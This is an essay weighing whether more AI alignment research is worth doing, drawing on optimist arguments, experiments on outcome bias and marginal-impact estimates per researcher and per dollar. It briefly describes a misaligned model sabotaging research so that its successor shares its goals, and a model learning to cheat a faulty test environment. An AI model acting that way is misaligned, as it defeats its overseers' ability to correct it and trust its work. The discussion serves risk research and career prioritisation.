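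Even if he is right about P(E), the good behaviour of most models shows little about what extra work would achieve, because extra work can only make a difference where existing tools are not enough. One of his examples, which he cited as a sign that alignment is easy, also suggests that research is productive. Cundy and Gleave trained detectors that spot lies from a model's internal activity and used them to train a model to be more honest. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

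However, he has argued separately that extra work would add little. In a comment on Hubinger's essay, he credited Anthropic's researchers with much of the progress and told them to keep going, while "the rest of us should go do something else". He added that "if we literally all quit now we'd be in terrible shape", but that current levels of investment seemed to be working. So he thinks the chance of success is poor if all work stops now, but good if it continues at its current level. He expects little from more effort because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, and can use each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable one. If companies will find and fix the failures anyway, outsiders who look for them are mostly duplicating work.

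That would be a good reason to expect little from extra work, provided developers can see and recover from the remaining failures. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models, but not that it would keep working. He argued that companies will use their models to design the next ones, and that a misaligned model could sabotage that research so that its successor shared its goals, without having to seize power itself. In a recorded debate, *Will we get alignment by default*, an opponent named Simon also argued that there may be only one chance to get alignment right and that present methods are too weak to scale. If either is right, developers won't be able to learn from some of the remaining failures afterwards, and only work done in advance could prevent them.

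Garriga-Alonso has proposed some work of this kind himself. On his page for a research mentoring programme, he calls the alignment of current models "basically solved" but lists unsolved problems for future ones, which companies may train much more heavily on results alone. Those models may also go on learning after release, so a check before release would not catch every problem. He suggests rehearsing such training now. One project would put a model in a faulty programming environment that rewards it whenever no test fails, to find out whether letting the model choose its own training data stops it from learning to cheat.

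He evidently thinks that some extra work could prevent some of the remaining failures. He objects to speculative work in particular, and people who quote him as saying that alignment needs nothing more leave out part of his view. Many other optimists also want the work to continue, including Shah, who favours significant effort although he thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely.

### Work that comes too early

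The economics writer Nicholas Decker is also an optimist, but he doubts the value of some alignment work for a reason that doesn't depend on his optimism. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, he argues that nobody can align a technology by theorising before it exists: "You can't align code that hasn't been written." Writers on LessWrong in the 2000s imagined AI as a discrete program that was an agent much as a person is, and did not anticipate machine learning. Decker expects developers to test AI systems and patch particular problems as they find them.

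A pessimist could accept this argument without changing any probabilities. It also has some historical support, since much of the early theory concerned systems unlike the ones companies later built. But Decker grants that the early theorists identified the basic problem, an AI that does things people don't want, and some plausible causes. The argument also applies only to theorising about systems that don't exist yet, not to experiments on existing ones. If it shows that such work is worth little today, it also implies that the work will be worth more once the systems arrive, which is a reason to postpone some of it and make sure enough people will be ready to do it.

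### When the remaining risk is too small to matter

An optimist can accept that extra work would reduce the risk and still say that the risk is too small to bother with, though few say so outright. Transformer points out that even a 5% risk of extinction from AI could exceed some estimates of the combined danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change.

When optimists say extra work on alignment is not worth doing, they usually mean that something else is more urgent. Garriga-Alonso's candidates include factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and the danger that one person or group gains permanent power over everyone else. He may be right that these are important, but to show that a researcher should switch to one of them, he would have to compare what the researcher could change there with what the same person could change in alignment. A 5% risk that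 is easy to reduce may be a better target than a 30% risk that is not. He also argues that people who work on a problem have an incentive to exaggerate it. That is a reason to distrust their estimates of the risk, but it doesn't help compare how much a researcher could change in each field.

The value of extra work also depends on where the remaining risk comes from. Imagine an optimist who puts the chance of failure at 5%: two percentage points from methods that stop working on more capable systems, two from companies that don't use methods known to work, and one from causes nobody can do anything about. More technical research could remove at most two of the five points, and better regulation at most another two. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that the world won't get it without regulation. Someone who agreed with him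 could accept that more technical research would achieve little and still think that extra work on regulation would achieve a lot.

An optimist's forecast usually depends on other people continuing to work on alignment. Suppose 1,000 people work on it, the chance of success is 95%, and it would fall to 90% if the 500 who work outside the AI companies all left. On average, each departure would lower the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. Any one of them could leave and correctly believe that success was still about 95% likely. If all 500 left for that reason, the risk of failure would double from 5% to 10%.

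## Experiments on why people judge effort by the odds of success

The pessimist and the optimist both draw their conclusions about extra work directly from the odds of success. Psychologists have seen people do something similar in small gambles, even when they are told exactly what their effort will achieve. Raising the chance of winning a prize by ten percentage points wins it one extra time in ten, whether the chance starts at 10% or at 80%, but people are more willing to pay for the rise from 80%.

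Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, expected the opposite. They thought that people who were already likely to win would see no need to try harder, and that people would compare ratios, so that going from 10% to 20% would feel like a bigger improvement than going from 80% to 90%. One pilot study changed their minds, and after nine full experiments they wrote that they had been "extremely wrong".

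### Typing for gift cards

In Lewis and Simmons's first laboratory test, 158 people decided whether to type "ab" over and over to improve their chances of winning each of 15 small prizes. For a $5 Amazon gift card, typing it 110 times raised the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%, and a computer chose the range at random. The two ranges are equally far from 50%, so a tendency to treat all extreme probabilities differently would affect both equally. One of each person's 15 draws was run for real, and anyone who had agreed to type for that prize had to do it.

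The odds that someone agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when the chance of winning was already high. For example, if half the participants agreed when the chance was low, about 78% would agree when it was high. The same preference appeared in several other experiments.

| What people decided | Number of people | Example of low chances | Example of high chances | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
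| Whether to type for a small prize | 158 | 3% to 15% | 85% to 97% | 3.45 |
| Whether to refuse a bonus that would lower their chance of a prize | 103 | 16% to 7% | 93% to 84% | 2.22 |
| Whether to take a costly step in an imagined situation | 422 | 5% to 12% | 88% to 95% | 1.48 |
| Whether to type, knowing they would learn if it had mattered | 181 | 3% to 15% | 85% to 97% | 2.11 |
| Whether to type for cash prizes of 10 cents to $2 | 114 | 4% to 29% | 71% to 96% | 1.75 |

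The imagined situations included suing someone, seeking investment for a start-up and giving a patient a painful treatment. They had the highest stakes in the table and produced the smallest effect. Because the stakes were imaginary, it is hard to tell whether the effect shrinks as stakes rise or whether people answer differently when nothing depends on their answers.

### Expecting to feel good about the effort

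Lewis and Simmons think the cause is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by whether it was sensible. They call this form "prospective" because people anticipate how they will later judge the effort. People expect to look back on it as worthwhile when their chance of winning is 90% and as wasted when it is 20%.

They tested this by asking 403 people to imagine a raffle for a $200 gift card. In one version, people already held 60 of the 100 tickets, bought ten more for $10, and won with one of their original tickets. In the other, they held 30, bought ten more for $10, and lost. The extra tickets didn't affect the outcome in either version, and the purchase was equally sensible in both, since it cost $10 and added $20 to the average winnings. But people rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 after a win and 3.18 after a loss.

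Lewis and Simmons describe the bias with a simple formula, in which w is a number between 0 and 1:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × value of the improvement + w × value of the final chance

The value of a chance here is the probability multiplied by the prize. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, someone would pay $2.60 to go from 80% to 90% but only $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%, although both improvements are worth $1. They would pay more in the first case because the final chance is higher, even though they would have had most of that chance anyway. The formula therefore mixes up the level of the chance with the difference that effort makes.

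It also predicts that people will overvalue small improvements in their chance of a large prize. In the experiment with cash prizes, people were more willing to type for a five-point rise in their chance of a large prize than for a 25-point rise in their chance of a prize one-fifth the size (odds ratio 2.37), even though the average gain was the same. Someone who expects alignment to succeed might similarly overvalue a tiny contribution to it because the stakes are so high.

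### Other explanations

An alternative explanation is regret. In the original typing experiment, people could find out that their effort had been wasted only if they typed and then lost, which was more likely when the odds were low. Lewis and Simmons repeated the experiment but promised to tell everyone whether their decision had affected the result, so the chance of learning that it had made no difference was the same at high and low odds. People were still more willing to type at high odds, but the odds ratio fell from 3.45 to 2.11. Regret may explain part of the original effect, although the margins of error for the two results overlap.

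Another possibility is that people are more sensitive to differences between high probabilities, perhaps because these are closer to certain success. If so, the same pattern should appear when people price each chance separately. Lewis and Simmons asked 140 people how much they would pay to raise their chance of winning a draw, for example from 3% to 9% or from 91% to 97%, and how much they would pay to enter the draw at each of those four chances. When asked directly about the rises, people offered about 45 cents more for those between high chances than for those between low ones. When Lewis and Simmons instead calculated the value of each rise by subtracting one entry price from the other, the difference was only about 6 cents, which could have been random.

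Participants might also have misread the question and priced the whole 97% chance instead of the increase to 97%, which would produce a similar pattern. Lewis and Simmons tried to prevent this by excluding people who failed questions about the instructions. They also asked 373 people how they would feel about an action if success or failure followed it. Those who expected to feel equally good either way showed no preference for improving high chances. This fits Lewis and Simmons's explanation well, but they didn't control how much outcome bias each person had, so something else could have caused both the bias and the preference.

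No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments, though ordinary outcome bias does have independent support. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants. They again found that people rated decisions more favourably after good outcomes. This supports an assumption behind prospective outcome bias, but it doesn't show that people put more effort into raising chances that are already high.

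### Certainty and zero

Psychologists had known for decades that people don't treat all percentage points alike. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered 72 people an imaginary choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of paying 2,500, a 66% chance of paying 2,400 and a 1% chance of paying nothing. Eighty-two percent chose the certain money.

Kahneman and Tversky then took a 66% chance of 2,400 pounds away from both options. That left a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and now only 17% chose the 2,400. In both problems, choosing the 2,400 means giving up a 33% chance of an extra 100 pounds to gain one percentage point in the chance of winning something. Most people were willing to do this to go from 99% to 100%, but not from 33% to 34%.

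People also overvalue the step from no chance to a small one. When asked to choose, 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 pounds to a certain 5 pounds, although the two are worth the same on average.

Probability weighting is the theory that people act as if each probability were replaced by a "decision weight", which changes fastest near 0 and 100%. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed this formula for it:

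decision weight = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the probability, and γ controls how strongly people distort it. They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. With that value, raising p from 99% to 100% adds about 8.8 percentage points of decision weight, compared with 5.5 for raising it from 0 to 1% and only half a point for raising it from 50% to 51%.

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) tested 17 of the original 1979 problems on 4,098 people in 19 countries, and the results replicated for 94% of the problems. The preference for certainty appeared in every country, though most of the effects were smaller than in the original study.

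### Solving most of a small problem

People also tend to judge help by the proportion of a problem it solves. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire. The plane would keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day wherever it went, but some camps held 11,000 refugees and others 250,000. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59%. These figures leave out students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

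The experiment also varied how much of a camp's need for clean water other countries were already meeting. In the large camps, the plane would raise this share either from 5% to 7% (early help) or from 93% to 95% (late help). Across all the camps, students rated late help slightly higher than early help, at 5.73 compared with 5.27, but they sent the plane almost equally often, 77% of the time for late help and 75% for early help.

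Slovic, in *Valuing life* (2024), attributes the effect of camp size to diminishing sensitivity, in which each life seems to matter less as more lives are at risk. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites further studies, by Bartels and by Jenni and Loewenstein, in which people were less willing to help the same number of victims when more people needed help.

Tractability also measures the share of a problem solved, but effective altruists multiply it by the importance of the whole problem. Someone who considers only the share will prefer solving half of a small problem to solving a hundredth of a problem a thousand times as large.

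### Three gains of one percentage point

Suppose three projects would each add one percentage point to the chance that alignment succeeds, starting from 5%, 50% and 95%. The projects are equally valuable if success is worth the same in each case, but the experimental results imply that people will judge them differently. In this table, the prices assume a $100 prize and w = 0.2, and the decision weights assume γ = 0.61.

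| Basis for the judgment | 5% to 6% | 50% to 51% | 95% to 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective outcome bias: price someone would pay | $2 | $11 | $20 |
| Probability weighting: increase in decision weight | 1.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Proportion solved: share of the chance of failure removed | 1.1% | 2% | 20% |

The gain from 95% to 96% ranks first in all three rows. Probability weighting makes the gain from 5% look better than the gain from 50%, while prospective outcome bias and the proportion solved make it look worse. An experiment that offered people all three gains could show which tendency is strongest.

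The order of the prices is more believable than their size, because a one-point improvement in the chance of winning $100 is worth $1 and few people would pay $20 for it. Lewis and Simmons accept this and suggest that w falls towards zero as the improvement gets smaller. In an online experiment where 392 people priced randomly chosen improvements, the preference for high chances was weaker when the improvement was small. A single researcher probably changes the chance that alignment succeeds by far less than one percentage point, so the bias might hardly affect how people judge that researcher's work.

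The prediction based on proportions also depends on which proportion people notice. Going from 5% to 6% removes about 1% of the chance of failure but raises the chance of success by a fifth. People who compared chances of success would rank the three gains in the opposite order, as Lewis and Simmons originally expected. Thinking in ratios is common. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a page in a catalogue of replications, describes a test with 7,228 people in which 49% would go to another branch of a shop for a discount on a cheap item, but only 32% would for a discount on a costly one.

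The wording made less difference in Lewis and Simmons's imagined situations. Half of the situations gave the chance of success and half gave the chance of failure. In both halves, people preferred to act when success was already likely, with odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.56.

### Pessimists, optimists and AI

Prospective outcome bias fits the pessimist's argument much better than the optimist's. A researcher who puts the chance of success at 5% expects to look back on years of work that ended in failure, which could make even a worthwhile gain feel pointless. At 95%, the bias makes extra work more attractive, so it can't explain why an optimist would think it isn't worth doing. The optimist's argument is closer to what Lewis and Simmons expected before their pilot study, which was that people who are likely to succeed will see no need to try harder.

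If Lewis and Simmons are right about why people judge effort by the odds of success, low odds should discourage people less when they have another way to judge their work, such as measuring progress in log-odds, as Yudkowsky does.

None of these experiments asked about AI. The participants, mostly students and online volunteers, made imaginary choices or played for prizes worth a few dollars. They also knew exactly how much difference each option would make, which nobody knows about alignment research. A researcher who avoids the field because success is unlikely may have good reason to think that extra work would also change little, as the log-odds model implies when a stays the same. The experiments show that people can confuse the odds of success with the value of effort, but to show that a particular researcher has done so, we would need to know how much difference the researcher thinks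 the work would make.

Another of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' experiments suggests a way to check one's judgment. They asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. When the students considered the diseases separately, 65% wanted more lives saved for the diseases that killed more people, and this group's median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. But when the students saw three treatments together, with the number of deaths before and after each one, most ranked them by how many lives they saved, and only about 16% ranked them by proportion. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment could similarly write down an increase in the chance of success from 5% to 6% next to one from 95% to 96%, assume both take the same effort, and ask whether they would make that effort for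 one but not the other.

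## Estimating what one more researcher or one more dollar changes

Comparing two increases in the chance of success first requires estimating how large an increase one person could cause. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made such an estimate in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and that understanding the problem really well might reduce that loss to 5%. Because so few people worked on the problem, he thought one more person could "easily" achieve a thousandth of that five-point improvement, which is one part in 20,000.

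The 10% is the level of risk, the five points are the effect of a whole research programme, and the thousandth is one person's share of that effect. Someone could accept the 10% and reject the other two figures. If a thorough understanding would cut the loss only to 9%, each person's effect would be one in 100,000. If the loss were 50% and the programme would cut it to 45%, each person's effect would still be one in 20,000.

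Christiano called the 10% "kind of a random number" and warned that he would give different figures if asked again. The estimate covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. It measures the expected value lost, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. The calculations below treat it as a 10% chance of losing everything.

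Later in the interview he described the programme as a thousand people working full time for 20 years. So one in 20,000 is the effect of a 20-year career, and one year of one researcher's work has an effect of one in 400,000.

### Average and marginal effect per person

Dividing five percentage points by 1,000 people gives the average effect per person. Christiano referred to a "marginal person", whose effect equals the average only if returns don't diminish. Suppose the first 50 people add nothing, each doubling of the field after that adds the same number of points, and the total reaches five points at 1,000 people. The first 500 people then add 3.8 points and the next 500 add 1.2. One more person would raise the chance of success by about one in 60,000, a third of the average.

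A 2022 forum post estimated the value of a career in AI safety by taking a 10% chance that the alignment community would avert disaster, in the scenarios where its work might matter, and dividing it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have far more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The commenter proposed instead that each doubling of all the quality-adjusted work ever done removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk, and suggested 5–10%.

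Here is how the rule works if the risk is 20%, each doubling removes a tenth of it, and the field grows from 1,000 people to 1,010:

risk after growth = 20% × 0.9^(log₂(1,010 ÷ 1,000)) = 19.97%

Adding ten researchers to a field of 1,000 is growth of 1%, or about 0.014 of a doubling. If each doubling lowers the risk by two percentage points, the ten newcomers together lower it by 0.03 points, or one in 33,000 each. If 1,000 researchers joined instead, the average reduction would be one in 50,000 each.

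This calculation treats 1% more people as 1% more work, which overstates their effect because the rule applies to cumulative work. If the field has already done 10,000 researcher-years and its 1,000 people will do another 10,000 over the next decade, ten more people working for the whole decade raise the total from 20,000 to 20,100. That is only 0.5% more, so each newcomer's chance falls to one in 66,000.

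The percentage in the rule should change with the level of risk. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk adds 0.13 to the log-odds of success, while removing a tenth of a 90% risk adds 0.75. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 90% and still assumes that research removes a tenth of the risk is treating research as nearly six times as effective in log-odds, without giving a reason.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down how a field's output depends on its size. Some people think one brilliant researcher will never solve alignment alone, but an organisation full of them might. If so, the person who completes the team adds more than the average member, and an estimate that assumes diminishing returns is too low.

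The average can also be misleading because researchers differ so much in how much they contribute. A forum writer modelled this in 2023 by assuming that a tenth of the people produce nine tenths of the effect. If a field of 350 people had lowered the risk by ten percentage points, the average person's effect would be 286 in a million, but the median person's would be 31 in a million. Someone who has no idea where they would rank should use the average, since they might be in the top tenth, but a research record makes a better guess possible.

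### Published estimates per person

Most of these estimates depend on the size of the field. A forum post in September 2025 counted about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The number of technical workers was growing by 21% a year, fast enough to double in under four years.

The count covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses people who do similar work elsewhere. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the centre had 18 technical staff, not the ten counted. The count also includes some people at the listed organisations who work on other things. With logarithmic returns, if the true number were 2,200, one more person would add half as much as they would if the count were right.

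The 2023 writer also estimated the effect of one more career, using logarithmic returns and assuming that growing the field from 350 people to 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in total. On those assumptions, one more career lowered the risk by 49 in a million, or about one in 20,000. This matches Christiano's answer, but the two calculations share so few inputs that the match is probably a coincidence. With 1,100 people in the field, the same formula gives one in 63,000.

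A much lower estimate comes from a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was choosing between AI safety and making money to give away. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), the student deliberately used sceptical inputs:

- a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe;
- a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of research;
- a career of 3.6 years between graduation and the arrival of AGI, worth 1.7 years of an average researcher's work because beginners produce less;
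- a total of about 15,000 researcher-years from the whole field;
- a 30% share for the student, on the assumption that other people would have done the rest anyway.

Putting these into the doubling rule gives a chance of about one in 50 million. The student still valued the career as much as donating $13.6 million to highly effective global health charities, mainly because they counted 90 billion present and future people as at stake.

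In May 2026 the student added a correction. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25%. The student had used a language model to find sources and couldn't say where the lower figure came from. Using 25% makes the career 33 times as valuable.

| Estimate | Effect of the work | People in the field | Effect of one person |
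|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Cuts a 10% loss to 5% | 1,000 for 20 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| Forum writer, 2023, logarithmic returns | 20 points if the field grows to 100,000 | 350 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Forum writer, 2023, constant returns | 10 points if the field grows to 10,000 | 350 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Student, 2026, with 0.75% risk | 5% of the risk per doubling | 1,100 | 1 in 50 million |
| Student, 2026, with 25% risk | 5% of the risk per doubling | 1,100 | 1 in 1.6 million |

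Even after the correction, the student's result is 80 times smaller than Christiano's, mainly because the student's career is short and the student subtracts what other people would have done. Before that subtraction, the student's figure per year of average-quality work is about one in 800,000, half of Christiano's.

No experiment supports any of these percentages. The student looked for a measurement of how much doubling the research lowers the risk and found only the commenter's suggestion.

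### Published estimates per dollar

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere posted in July 2026 but wrote some years earlier, estimates the cost of lowering existential risk through AI safety work. He assumed that the AI safety community had lowered the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that this took 300 to 10,000 people working for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. On these assumptions, lowering the risk by 0.01 points costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. This is an average cost, so the next 0.01 points may cost more or less.

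Sempere's median cost is $27 million, but his mean is $94 billion because it includes a few cases in which the community achieved almost nothing. If a million dollars is equally likely to buy one unit of risk reduction or a thousandth of a unit, the average cost of a unit is about $500 million, even though a million dollars buys about half a unit on average. Rather than the average cost of a unit, donors should care about the average risk reduction their money buys. By that measure, Sempere's model gives 0.01 points for about $7.4 million. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, that is one in 740,000 per researcher-year, fairly close to Christiano's one in 400,000.

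A newer figure comes from a website that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. According to a commenter, the site put the cost of lowering existential risk through AI safety at $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, or $120 million for 0.01 percentage points. The site's creator explained in *Introducing Impact List* that language models did most of the research behind its estimates. The creator acknowledged that the site doesn't separate average from marginal effects, or adjust for donations that replace someone else's. A donor therefore can't take $120 million as the price of the next 0.01 points.

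Some other dollar figures measure what a reduction in risk is worth rather than what it costs. Sempere illustrates the difference with his headphones, which he valued at $6,000 or more but could buy for less than $500. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy once used a figure equivalent to $20 billion for a 0.01-point reduction. Sempere reads this as the most it could pay before global health became a better use of the money.

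In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones made a similar calculation for whole countries. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones concluded that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is, which has to be estimated separately from the value of the lives.

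### How much tractability can vary

Doubling alignment research might remove 5% or 10% of the risk, but it is hard to see why it couldn't remove only 0.001%. Thomas Kwa gave a reason to doubt a figure that low in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He measured tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and took 10% as typical.

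If a problem were ten times less tractable than that, each doubling of resources would solve an expected 1% of it, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thought humanity could do better than this on most solvable problems, including starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it completely, and people rarely find an important, neglected problem like that. Most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling.

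In the example with a 20% risk and 1,000 people, a newcomer has a one in 33,000 chance of making the difference if each doubling removes 10% of the risk. The chance is one in 345,000 if each doubling removes 1% of the risk, and one in 5,000 if it removes 50%. Kwa's range is narrow compared with the differences in size between problems, which can be a factor of a million, but it is wide enough to change someone's choice of career.

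Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion from his threshold model. If the total work done so far must grow 100-fold to give an even chance of success, each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points to that chance. If it must grow 10,000-fold, each doubling adds 3.8 points, so a 100-fold error in estimating the work needed only halves the gain per doubling.

Kwa listed several exceptions. Returns may be far from logarithmic. Clearing rubbish from a garden is one example, since each lorry-load costs about the same to remove. A commenter's example was COVID vaccines. Raising the total budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither amount would cover distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. A problem may also be impossible to solve, or nobody may know where to begin,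 which Kwa thought was the case for teleportation.

The lack of a plan is the exception most relevant to alignment. One commenter noted that MIRI's Rob Bensinger had said MIRI saw no promising way to attack the core problem. If MIRI is right, the lower end of Kwa's range doesn't apply, and a doubling might remove much less than 1% of the risk.

Another commenter thought that failure alone could push a problem below the range, and gave the example of a student who has spent 100 hours on a problem and tried every method they know. The student might reasonably give themselves less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. Someone replied that an academic field is less likely to get stuck than one student, because it can bring in new ideas, but was unsure which comparison fits real problems better.

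### What would have happened anyway

Estimates of one person's effect often leave out what other people would do without that person. Christiano's 10% allows for some of this. He listed several "saving throws", or other ways that harm might be avoided. The problem might not exist, developers might cope with it by trial and error, researchers might solve it on paper in advance, or people might decline to build a system they had good reason to fear. The 10% covers only cases where all of these fail, so it excludes cases that would have turned out well without the programme.

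Christiano noted that the saving throws are correlated, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system. That makes the remaining 10% harder to reduce, since such a society may not use a solution even if a researcher finds one.

When other people are working on the same problem, extra work mostly brings their solution forward. Cotton-Barratt calculated that if the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work each year, one extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. For most inventions, the benefit is nine more hours of use, but for alignment it comes from the chance that dangerous AI arrives during those hours. If its arrival is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and other people would have found the solution during that decade, the chance is one in 10,000. If they would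 have found it long before or long after the period when such AI might arrive, the chance is close to zero.

Cotton-Barratt also counted a smaller benefit, that once the problem is solved, the people who would have finished the job can do something else. He expected this to change the total by at most a factor of two in nearly all cases where a problem is worth working on.

His calculation assumes that other people don't react to the extra work, so it could be too high or too low. Good early results might attract more funding, or other funders might see that the best projects have been taken and leave. Similarly, if an equally good candidate would have taken a job, the person who takes it adds only whatever that candidate goes on to do instead.

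The student's 30% is a guess about this, based partly on growth at MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers. Applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew 1.25-fold. The student took this gap as evidence against being fully replaceable. It could equally mean that more people are competing for each job, which would make any one of them easier to replace.

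Effort may also rise sharply after a warning. Christiano expected people to worry more if the problem turned out to be hard, because a clear demonstration that current methods fail would be much more persuasive than today's arguments. Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier example become 10,000 halfway through the decade. The total reaches 65,000 researcher-years instead of 20,000, and the risk is lower. One person who works for the whole decade then achieves about a quarter as much as in the earlier example.

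If there is an even chance of such a surge, the person's expected effect falls to 63% of what it was. Calculating the effect from the average total of 42,500 researcher-years gives only 42%, which is too low because most of the expected effect comes from the case where the surge doesn't happen.

### When the deadline is early

For the same reason, research counts for more if advanced AI comes soon, since fewer people will have had time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He multiplied three ratios, using median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

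value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for late AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 is the estimated likelihood of early arrival relative to late arrival. The 1.5 reflects that today's researchers have a better idea of what will be useful for systems that are close. The 10 means that researchers would have done ten times as much work by the time AI arrived in the late scenario as in the early one. Multiplying the three gives an estimate that work for the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less likely.

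His second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today will still be 1% larger at the deadline, and a late deadline no longer dilutes today's contribution. Extra work is then worth more on a problem that has received less work so far, and the median guess was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI. This made work for early AI 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work for late AI, so work for late AI was still about one and a half times as valuable.

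Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He also warned that switching from one person's guesses to another's could reverse the conclusion. In the first model, combining everyone's lowest guesses gives 0.12, and combining everyone's highest gives 153.

These guesses are more than ten years old. The default forecast in the student's calculator puts AGI in about 2033, within the period that Cotton-Barratt called early. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and the other guesses still hold, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so work that would help soon is the better choice under both.

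An early deadline also leaves each person less time. In the earlier example, if AI arrives after five years instead of ten, each researcher-year is worth about 40% more, but a newcomer can work only half as many years, so their total contribution is worth 30% less.

AI systems may also do much of the safety research, which would add to the work that would happen anyway. Suppose AI systems do as much safety research as the 1,000 people in the example with a five-year deadline. The total is then 20,000 researcher-years again, and each human researcher-year is worth what it was with a ten-year deadline. A newcomer who works for five years therefore contributes half as much as one who expected to work for ten. An estimate that counts only human researchers may need to revise its baseline of work that would happen anyway, as well as its headcount.

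### Allowing for harm

Sempere counted only the benefits of AI safety work in his estimate. He thought technical research was relatively harmless, but he wasn't sure that the AI safety community's overall effect had been good. People connected with the community were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and less scrupulous people may have learned from its warnings how powerful AI could become.

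Readers of the student's post raised the same concern. One believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. This reader also suspected that work on aligning current models was drawing people away from research that would matter more for much smarter models. Another thought that even useless work does harm because it distracts people and can give them false hope.

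The student suggested modeling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The next table applies this and the other corrections to one of ten people who join a field of 1,000 for a decade when the risk is 20%.

| Assumption added | Chance that one person makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Each doubling of the field removes a tenth of the risk | 1 in 33,000 |
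| The field has already done 10,000 researcher-years | 1 in 66,000 |
| There is an even chance of a tenfold surge in effort halfway through | 1 in 105,000 |
| Other people would have done 70% of the person's work anyway | 1 in 350,000 |
| There is a 10% chance that research raises the risk | 1 in 430,000 |

The corrections make the first estimate 13 times smaller, and the guess about replaceability reduces it the most. The last figure is the net effect after subtracting the chance of causing a catastrophe.

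A 10% chance of harm makes little difference, but at 40% the person's net effect falls to one in 1.5 million, and at just over 50% it reaches zero. These percentages describe the field as a whole, and some projects are much more likely to backfire than others. One of the student's readers advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they could explain how past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

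## Using the estimates to choose between technical work and governance

A funder who has estimated what one more alignment researcher adds still has to decide whether the money would do more in governance, meaning the laws, treaties and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. One argument for leaving governance out goes like this:

1. Researchers will probably solve technical alignment.
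2. Governments will probably fail to agree on limits to AI.
3. So extra resources should go to technical work, which is the surer bet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to accepting both premises. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that he believes people can build AI safely. But he doesn't draw the conclusion, and in the same essay he asks for laws that would let the government block dangerous models.

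The chances of success alone don't determine whether technical work or governance is the better use of extra money. Suppose technical alignment has a 70% chance of success, and $10 million more would raise it by 0.1 percentage points. A treaty has a 10% chance, and the same $10 million would raise that by 0.3 points. If the two successes are worth the same, the treaty is three times as good a use of the money, although it will probably fail either way. If the starting chances stay the same but the money adds 0.3 points to technical alignment and 0.1 to the treaty, technical work is three times as good.

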